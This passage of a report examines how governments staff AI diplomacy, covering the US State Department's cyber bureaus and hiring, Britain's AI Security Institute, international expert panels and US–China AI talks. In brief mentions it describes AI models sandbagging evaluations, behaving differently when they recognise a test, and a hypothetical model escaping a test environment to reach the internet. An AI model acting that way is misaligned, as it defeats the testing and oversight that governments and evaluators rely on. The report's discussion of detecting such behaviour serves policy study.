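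The cyber bureau had more formal protection, because Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Rubio, then a senator, voted for the law, according to CyberScoop. In April 2025 Senator Angus King, who had co-chaired the commission that first proposed the bureau, warned that breaking it up would "contradict the clear statutory language authored by Congress". The department broke up the bureau three months later.

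The law probably did help preserve the bureau's name and its most senior post. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady as the second cyber ambassador, by 51 votes to 47 in a single vote on more than 70 nominees. The post had been vacant for about 19 months. Cassady came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms, and had worked at the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear how much influence he would have because his bureau had been split into three. At his hearing, senators asked whether the United States should sell advanced chips to China, a central question in AI diplomacy. He said he did not yet have a strong view. Nominees often avoid committing themselves, so his answer is weak evidence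 of what he knows.

A law can more easily require a ministry to have an office than ensure that the office is effective. Legal mandates did not protect the climate negotiators or the science adviser's post either.

The cyber bureau also had a good reputation. Keith Self, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee, said at a hearing in April 2025 that its work was important. Painter said that foreign governments and companies had praised having a single office to deal with. These supporters did not decide who kept a job at the department, so their support did not prevent the cuts, but it may matter more for rebuilding. After the 2017 demotion, members of Congress kept pressing for a new office until the department created one, and by August 2025 House committee staff were drafting provisions to strengthen the bureau again.

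### The Bureau of Emerging Threats

The department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026, almost a year after Rubio announced it. The bureau deals with cyberattacks, weapons in space and the misuse of technologies such as AI and quantum computing, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Officials told ABC News that it would focus on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups (*State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*).

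teiss, a British cyber security news site, named three officials in charge. Anny Vu had been acting head of the embassy in Beijing, Jon Piechowski had run public diplomacy at the embassy in Madrid, and Mary Bischoping had been responsible for Afghanistan and Pakistan. None of these was a technical job. Vu's experience in Beijing is clearly relevant to a bureau concerned with China, but all three would have to rely on the specialists who moved over from the old bureau, such as those who had worked on the UN norms.

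This division separates the dangers of AI from the rest of AI policy, but some proposals involve both. A proposal for international testing of frontier models, for example, would concern the Bureau of Emerging Threats because of the dangers and the cyber bureau because of technical standards. Either bureau might have to clear a negotiating position that the other had drafted.

Civil servants at the department may also be losing some job security. In August 2026 the department was looking for more posts to convert to a category whose holders the government can dismiss at will, according to Heckman (2026), in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*. An employee said the search was "moving relatively fast", although it was at an early stage. Civil servants' main advantage over fellows and rotating diplomats has been that they tend to stay, and converting specialists'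 posts would weaken that advantage.

### "Super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he was officially renaming artificial intelligence, because the old name made the technology sound "fake". The same day Michael Drager, a senior official in the bureau that runs US missions to the UN, told its staff by email to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in "our documents and positions" (Lee 2026, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*, Associated Press). An executive order then extended the change to the whole government.

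In October a State Department cable required the new term "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles, with exceptions for legal language and historical records (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). In early December some other agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

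The change could cause confusion in talks. Giella explains that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that would exceed human abilities. Some of the hardest questions about frontier AI concern the difference between such a system and the models that companies sell today. An American diplomat who calls both "super intelligence" will have to explain each time which one they mean, and a foreign counterpart may suspect that the ambiguity is deliberate. The exception for legal language probably keeps the old term in treaty drafts, which limits the problem.

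The episode also shows how quickly political leaders can change the wording of official positions. Drager's email, which changed technical wording, went out within hours of a speech, while most of the experts in this history spent years trying to get a sentence into a text.

### Hiring specialists at mid-career

The department's other source of technical expertise is the Lateral Entry Pilot Program, which Congress ordered in a law for the 2017 fiscal year. The department launched it about seven years later, in January 2024, as a five-year trial. Entrants join at the middle ranks FP-03 or FP-02. Federal Times reported advertised salaries of $98,697 to $191,900.

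The department planned to hire about 35 people in the first year and about 30 in each later year, according to Federal News Network's *State Dept seeks mid-career experts to join Foreign Service*. They would cover seven fields, one of them cyberspace and emerging technologies. An even split would have given each field about five people in the first year. About 4,000 people signed up for an online briefing. Cyberspace was among the first fields the department advertised, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024).

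Candidates did not have to take the written Foreign Service test, but they did face the same assessment as other applicants, with a group exercise, a case study and an interview. The State Department's *Lateral Entry Pilot Program (LEPP)*, a presentation for applicants, gives the entry requirements:

| Highest degree | Specialised experience for FP-03 | Specialised experience for FP-02 |
|---|---|---|
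| Bachelor's | 10 years | 12 years |
| Master's | 8 years | 10 years |
| Doctorate | 6 years | 8 years |

FP-02 candidates also need a foreign language and at least four years' experience of supervising people. These requirements are sensible for a senior diplomat but poorly suited to recruiting frontier AI specialists. The field is young, and many people who have trained or tested the most capable models probably have too little experience to qualify, even for the lower rank. Those who do qualify can often earn far more at a company. The presentation also lists eleven qualities that successful candidates show, including negotiation, teamwork and cultural adaptability but not technical skill. However, a panel that includes subject experts scores applicants' knowledge at an earlier stage.

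Entrants must complete only one assignment in their own field. They then apply for postings like any other mid-level officer, follow the generalist career path and must win tenure within five years. An AI specialist could therefore be processing visas or reporting on elections a few years after joining. The department may see this as an advantage, because it spreads knowledge across the service and lets entrants compete for promotion on the same terms as everyone else. It is a drawback for a ministry that wants to keep an expert on frontier AI, because the scheme mostly turns specialists into generalists.

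The diplomats' union, the American Foreign Service Association, opposed the pilot from the start. Its president, Tom Yazdgerdi, worried about career diplomats' morale and wanted the department to train its existing staff. He said the department had struggled to keep mid-career entrants in similar schemes. He called this evidence anecdotal, and the union has an interest in protecting its members' promotions, but whether entrants stay is the right test for the pilot.

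In October 2026 the department announced another recruitment round, this time for people who could manage foreign aid and respond to disasters. The government had by then closed its aid agency, USAID, and dismissed about 2,000 of its Foreign Service staff. A statement by the union AFSA, *State Department’s Lateral Entry Recruitment Program Exposes the Absurdity and Waste*, compared this to firing the fire department and then advertising for people who can hold a hose. Former USAID officers would have to pass the entrance assessment to return to work they had done for years. The union wants the department to take them back at their old level, and a bill in Congress would let diplomats who lost their jobs return without retaking the written test, according to *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price* (Newhouse, 2026).

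Staff whom the department laid off in 2025 had little success in its hiring process, Heckman reported that month. There seem to be no public figures on how many people the pilot has hired since 2024, how many of them know about AI, or how many still work there.

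## AI institutes, summits and expert panels as advisers to diplomats

The US State Department lost many of its AI specialists in 2025, and most other foreign ministries never had many. Governments have mostly put their frontier AI experts in AI institutes, which are public bodies that test the most capable models. They have attached these institutes to science or commerce departments. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. Japan's is in an agency under the economy ministry. For diplomats, an AI institute is a technical agency like the US national laboratories, but none existed before November 2023.

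### How Britain staffed its institute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on general-purpose AI models with £100 million to spend. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chairman in June. He reported that DSIT had one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived.

That November the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It announced the change on the second day of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute's first task was to set up a system to test new models before their release. Ministers also expected it to be useful abroad. Its evidence would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

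DSIT (2026) told Parliament in its annual report that by March 2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 of the most advanced models. The institute reports funding of £66 million a year and has priority access to the government's supercomputers.

The institute calls itself a startup inside government and hired its leaders accordingly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led an AI governance team at OpenAI and was the prime minister's adviser on AI. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The policy staff came from the prime minister's office, the security services and various companies. The institute does not mention diplomats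 in this account of its staff.

Pay helps to explain how the institute recruited so quickly. Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, including a technical allowance, according to an advert reposted by Jobs Radar. The top of that range is higher than the salary the Foreign Office offered its chief scientific adviser in 2024. The advertised job was outside the government's usual pay scale for digital specialists because it required deep knowledge of frontier AI. AI companies can pay far more, but a foreign ministry hiring on diplomatic pay scales would struggle to compete even with the institute.

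In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse that works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

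### Turnover and jobs in industry

The AI Security Institute's researchers can stay on one subject without damaging their careers, as the test-ban seismologists could, but its leaders have changed quickly. By October 2026 Beaumont, Leung and Irving had all left the posts described above, and the institute was inviting people to express interest in the job of research director. It was less than three years old, so none of the three can have served longer than a diplomat on an ordinary posting. How long the less senior researchers stay is probably more important.

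Leung gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons but stayed at the institute as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government can therefore still ask for her advice, whereas Denmark could not easily consult its technology ambassador after he joined Microsoft.

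Matt Clifford's move was closer to the Danish case. An entrepreneur, he helped to organise the Bletchley summit for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, later advised Sunak's successor on AI, and chaired ARIA, a British research funding agency. In 2026 he accepted a job with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests. A committee chair in the House of Commons wrote to the government to raise concerns about his "global lobbying role". He resigned from ARIA in September, but a committee chair said that questions about conflicts of interest remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Someone who has arranged a summit knows which governments were flexible and why, and that knowledge is valuable to a company that deals with those governments.

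### Access to unreleased models

Companies voluntarily let the institute test models before release, so it knows things that most governments do not. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government relied on agreements instead. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind.

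The US government interrupted this arrangement in 2026. In June it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the British prime minister's office lobbied for an exemption (Ingham 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). In early September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to the institute (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Then the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. An official said this was "Because they're American companies" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came as the two companies were launching several new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI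 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The White House had reversed its position by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

So the scientists could not have done their work without diplomacy. In these accounts, the AI minister and the prime minister's staff did the diplomatic work. British diplomats in Washington may well have helped, since such lobbying mostly happens out of public view, but nobody has credited the Foreign Office with it.

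### What the experts contributed to the summits

Experts can help a summit by supplying wording that governments agree to. They can also change the mood, by persuading ministers that a danger is real or giving rival governments something to discuss. Changes of mood matter, but they are much harder to trace than agreed wording, and participants tend to claim credit for them.

At the Bletchley summit on 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI risks. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, particularly in cyber security and biotechnology. The British government had published a discussion paper on the same dangers a week earlier, so its technical staff may have influenced the wording. Hogarth's taskforce also prepared short demonstrations of AI risks for the delegates. These could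 have affected the mood but not the declaration, which governments published on the day the summit opened.

The two organisers were a sensible pair. Clifford knew the technology industry, and Jonathan Black was a senior official who had prepared G7 and G20 summits for Britain, so neither had to learn the other's job in a few months.

RUSI's commentary, written a few months before the summit, suggested that such meetings could get officials moving by signalling interest from heads of government, but raised the concern that they would use up officials' time and lead to little in practice. Bletchley did prompt bureaucratic action, and its main practical result was that several governments set up institutes after it.

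The experts' influence is easier to see in the texts from the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union promised that their institutes would cooperate on the science of AI safety, a promise that concerns the institutes' own work. Separately, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would consider a model intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model that they could not keep below it. The companies' promise goes further, but it is voluntary and governments did not negotiate it with each other.

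At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, which about 60 other governments supported. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The second complaint could easily have come from the institute, which had spent a year testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. But the US vice president, JD Vance, had attacked heavy regulation at the summit, and Britain had reason to stay close to Washington. Kyle renamed the institute three days later, which suggests that ministers had already decided to talk about security and wanted the institute to match. On the four levels of evidence, this case shows only that the government had experts available.

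The 2026 summit in New Delhi focused more on spreading the benefits of AI, a subject on which the institutes' tests provide less evidence.

The strongest claim for an individual's influence came when Leung stepped back and Narayan credited her with "securing a landmark AI deal between the UK and Ukraine". Ministers' farewell statements tend to be generous, and he gave no details of what she did. But she held a technical post while advising the prime minister, so she could have assessed a proposal and given her view to the person deciding on it. Moniz had a similar advantage in the Iran talks.

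### Joint tests and the network of institutes

The promise made in Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. According to Beaumont, it has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

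The members have run joint tests, in which teams from several countries try the same tasks on the same model. American, British and Singaporean experts began with Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore then led a larger exercise in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to find out whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The British and American institutes also jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the models were released in late 2024.

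This joint testing resembles the trials in which seismologists practised exchanging data before the nuclear test ban. A treaty that relied on testing AI models would need different countries' testers to get comparable results, and they can only find out whether they do by trying. There are large differences, though. The seismologists' group included the Soviet Union, whereas China does not belong to the network of institutes. AI models also change in a way that earthquakes did not, since a company may replace a model within months of a joint test.

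### The American centre

The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2023, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. In April 2024 the US and British institutes agreed to test models jointly. The US commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed the agreement, so the institutes' most important early diplomacy did not need a foreign minister.

The institute's influence abroad fell with the change of president. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The US delegation to that month's Paris summit reportedly included none of the institute's technical staff. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which gave its experts the job of defending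 a position the government had already taken.

The US center for AI safety now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a small organisation in some trouble. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent agency is now acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

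Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. A direct route to the White House may also give the centre's advice more influence in Washington. But its silence about its tests makes that advice less useful to diplomats abroad, because a negotiator cannot ask another government to rely on a test that no outsider has seen.

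### Two international panels

Governments can also take advice from experts who do not work for any of them. Two bodies now offer this on AI.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The British government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it, and the British institute provides the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second report. Over 30 countries and several international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish.

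The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The UN secretary-general proposes a list and the General Assembly appoints |
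| Limits on nationality | No formal limit | No more than two from one country |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | AI in general, except military uses |
| What they may say | Evidence, without recommending policies | Evidence that is relevant to policy, without prescribing it |
| Main audience | The AI summits | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first held in July 2026 |

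Governments do not approve the safety report or the UN panel's text line by line, as they do with the climate panel, which makes the experts faster and probably franker. The safety report's second full edition came out just over a year after its first, and no delegation could delete a paragraph. But a diplomat who quotes the report cannot say that the other side has already agreed to the wording. The United States supported the first full report but declined to back the second, and it can dismiss the UN panel by pointing to its vote.

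Neither body has a treaty negotiation to inform, either. Governments come to the summits and the Global Dialogue to discuss AI and issue statements. The experts are therefore working at the agenda-setting stage, where Rietig rated academics' influence on the climate talks as high. The clearest uses of the report so far have been domestic. Kyle, for example, cited it to Parliament when explaining the British institute's new name.

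Bengio chairs the safety report, sits on the UN panel and belongs to the British institute's advisory board. Haas would expect such overlaps in an epistemic community. They could help governments agree on what the risks are. They could also make the advice look narrower than the range of views in the field, since AI researchers disagree sharply about how likely the worst outcomes are.

### Governments without an institute

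Most countries cannot spend £66 million a year on testing AI, so some borrow methods instead. Kenya joined the network without an institute on the British scale and took part in the exercise that tested models in Kiswahili. Its officials could contribute knowledge of the language, which the richer members lacked, and see how the others ran their tests. Singapore and Rwanda wrote a guide to AI policy in 2024 to share experience among small states. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point, but a government needs engineers to use it. Officials can get training from university programmes such as the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab.

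Advice from outside scientists helped the small island states greatly in the climate talks, and their opponents could check the science because climate researchers publish their data. Frontier AI is harder to check. Only the developer and a few invited testers can examine a model before its release, so a government without access has to trust the company or another government's institute. Even Britain, which has the best-funded institute, lacked this access to some models for part of September 2026.

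### Who in the foreign ministry can ask the questions

An AI institute may know a great deal that never reaches a negotiator. Suppose another government proposes a treaty clause requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities before release. Beaumont writes that the institute has been developing methods to detect "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A diplomat who had never heard of sandbagging might accept the clause as it stood, without asking how testers would notice it or whether the clause should also allow tests after release. The institute could answer both questions in an afternoon, but someone in the foreign ministry has to know to ask them.

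This link seems weak in Britain, where even the Foreign Office's chief scientific adviser did not have to understand emerging technology to get the job. In 2023 RUSI noted that the ministry had separate departments for cyber policy and international technology policy, and asked whether it should merge them. RUSI also urged foreign ministries to expand their own research staff along with their policy teams, because otherwise they would get less value from both. Beaumont's review of 2025 described exercises and briefings for "national security partners and across government", but did not name the Foreign Office.

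The AI Security Institute's advice seems to reach people quickly when they have direct access to it. In April 2026 ministers wrote an open letter to British businesses about cyber threats from AI, soon after the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos was substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before (techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026)). The institute's directors can also address the prime minister directly, as they did in a letter published in late November (de Zoete and Burnikell 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). People with less direct access may have to wait. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and received no confirmation until September.

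None of this proves that diplomats lacked advice they needed. Briefings on AI security are often secret, and the Foreign Office may be among the partners Beaumont did not name. The weak link may also matter less than it seems, because other parts of government have done much of the diplomacy on frontier AI. Technology ministers signed the agreement with the Americans, the prime minister's representatives prepared Bletchley, and the AI minister reportedly won back access to the models. Each had experts close by, and on this evidence Britain managed without many technical staff in its foreign ministry.

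Sending technology ministers and AI institute staff works best for summits and for talks with a friendly government about one subject. It is less suited to the UN, where diplomats at each country's mission in New York handle the negotiations. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, for example, led the talks on the terms of the scientific panel. The missions also deal with dozens of other subjects at the same time. A technology minister is unlikely to sit through months of such meetings, and an institute with about 100 technical staff cannot send someone to each.

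Burnham has promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common international safety standards for AI, according to Butcher. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China while it handles a delicate situation at home, where calls for regulation are growing. The institute's staff can say which tests are reliable enough to become a standard. British officials will then have to find out which of those tests Washington and Beijing would accept, and go back to the staff with the right questions when they would accept none.

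## The US–China talks on AI: who was sent

Any common standard for testing frontier AI depends heavily on the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models. Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. A new set of talks, led by different departments, began in 2026. The public record, mostly short official statements and remarks to reporters, shows which departments took part but hardly anything about how many of the people they sent understood the technology.

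### The delegations in Geneva

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that experts from both governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Their delegations met on 14 May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Chhabra was senior director for technology at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Other members came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America and Oceania department, co-chaired the meeting, according to *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) in the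 Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

The White House listed six bodies in the Chinese delegation: the foreign ministry, the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. A regional diplomat led this delegation, which came largely from domestic departments, while both American leaders worked on technology policy. Neither American's job required a scientific background.

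Technical staff could have come from the Chinese science and industry ministries or from the US Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The White House did not mention the institute, and neither government named a scientist or engineer. This is weak evidence that none attended, since governments rarely publicise junior delegates. Agencies may also have briefed the delegations' leaders beforehand. Still, the Geneva talks do not clearly reach even the first of the four levels of evidence.

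### What each government wanted

A senior US official told reporters before the meeting that the Americans were "focused on how both sides define risk and safety", according to The Washington Post. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* reported that the Americans expected no concrete results. An official said US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China were "not up for negotiation", according to the South China Morning Post (2024). A second official said other countries would take the American approach to safe AI more seriously if Washington was seen to engage with Beijing.

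China wanted to discuss the risks of AI and how the world should govern it, and to complain about the chip restrictions. At the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied to have held it, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account, judged that consensus was very limited.

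Sending more scientists would probably not have changed this. The two governments disagreed most sharply about chip exports, which the Americans had ruled out discussing and which no machine learning researcher could have settled. Experts could have helped more with the question of how each side defined risk, by comparing the tests that each country ran on its models, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that they did.

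### Human control of nuclear weapons

People usually credit these contacts with one concrete result, which came six months later. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said there that the two countries had never made this statement before. In a transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, he called it an important step on AI safety and risk.

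Sullivan's description and the timing are the main evidence for a link to the Geneva talks, but the evidence against a large role for technical advice is stronger. Neither government listed nuclear weapons among the subjects discussed in Geneva, and the White House did not list the Pentagon or China's defence ministry among the participants. The American position did not change in Lima, because the United States had already made the same commitment on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and had joined Britain and France in a similar pledge that year. China's willingness to state the principle jointly was new, but the public record does not show whether Xi needed persuading or who persuaded him.

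Political timing is another possible explanation. Donald Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier, and this was the last meeting between Biden and Xi as presidents. Both leaders had reason to want a result, and this one required little of them, since neither had to change its weapons or admit inspectors.

Officials don't need to understand machine learning to agree that a person should decide whether to start a nuclear war. An expert would have been more useful for discussing a risk the statement doesn't address, that a president makes the decision but relies on an AI system that has wrongly identified an incoming attack. A rule about the final decision would not prevent this mistake, so the governments would also have to discuss their warning systems, which both keep secret.

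### The scientists' own meetings

AI scientists from the two countries have also met without their governments, in what diplomats call "track two" talks. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, with later meetings in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist.

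In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the official talks in Geneva, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they called for an international body that would get governments to adopt minimum safety measures, including model registration.

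These ideas resemble some later official positions. When Xi met Trump in November 2026, he said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the Chinese government had used almost the same words about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, five months before the scientists met in Beijing, so the scientists may have reinforced this position but cannot have created it. Their specific red lines do not appear in either government's account of the official talks.

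There is better evidence that people from unofficial talks had contact with those following the official ones. In the autumn of 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an article on what the next official talks should cover. Its author consulted core participants in track two talks, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article does not attribute any proposal to the scientists, so it shows that they had a route to officials but not whether anyone used their advice.

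The scientists look like an epistemic community, but without the two governments' internal papers, outsiders cannot show that the scientists changed an official position.

### Economic officials take over

The Geneva talks seem to have had no second round. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former officials thought the new talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China could learn about American weaknesses in the same way, so both governments have a reason to limit what their best-informed experts say, or not to send them.

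US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. An official told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, that he and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, were "the point guys on China". On 20 September they met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

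| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US leaders | Senior director at the National Security Council; acting technology envoy at the State Department | Treasury secretary, with the trade representative |
| Chinese leader | Head of a regional department in the foreign ministry | Vice premier |
| Agenda | AI | Trade, critical minerals and AI |
| Result | No joint statement | Prepared a summit that agreed on a regular dialogue and an alert channel |

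The foreign ministries had become less important on both sides. The State Department's 2025 cuts had eliminated the technology envoy's office, whose acting head had co-led the Geneva delegation. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

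Bessent had some advantages over the Geneva delegates. He could speak for the cabinet, and Curi and Caputo's sources said that companies trusted him. The Treasury also had recent experience of one AI risk from working with the 11 largest US banks to fix software weaknesses that new models might exploit. However, it does not test models itself. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported Bessent as saying that the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies know their own models better than any official does, but they compete with Chinese developers. The US government's testing centre may also have advised him, since it reports informally to the White House, but the public accounts of the talks do not mention it.

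The table does not establish that the seniority of the officials explains the difference in results, because conditions had also changed. Heads of AI companies were now calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety, and Chinese models had become much stronger. Bloomberg Intelligence put them about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The 2026 agreements also left most technical questions for later.

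### An alert channel without an agreed threshold

After a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used the term "artificial intelligence".

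It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In 1958 experts in Geneva worked out a monitoring system before diplomats began to negotiate, but this time the leaders announced the channel first.

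Someone with technical knowledge will have to define an incident. For instance, a model might break out of a test environment and reach the internet, but engineers might stop it before it does any damage. The other government would never hear about it if only harmful events counted, but if every unexpected action counted, the channel would carry far more alerts than anyone could assess. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to settle which events each side must report, how quickly, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. It also proposed a common scale of risk, because the two sides cannot coordinate if they mean different things by "major risk".

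American specialists wanted to start with smaller steps. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, suggested "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought that technical exchanges could improve safety without binding either country. He mentioned the problem of testing models that may behave differently when they recognise a test. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a template for now, partly because governments lack the data needed for such negotiations.

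Bessent adopted part of this agenda when he said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan had proposed something similar a month earlier, but AI institutes in several countries had been doing the same since 2024, so the idea could have come from many people.

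After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced another agreement, this time on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would seem to forbid a missile defence system that fires automatically, while the second would probably allow it. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. A summit readout can leave things out, but without an agreed text it is hard to know what China accepted.

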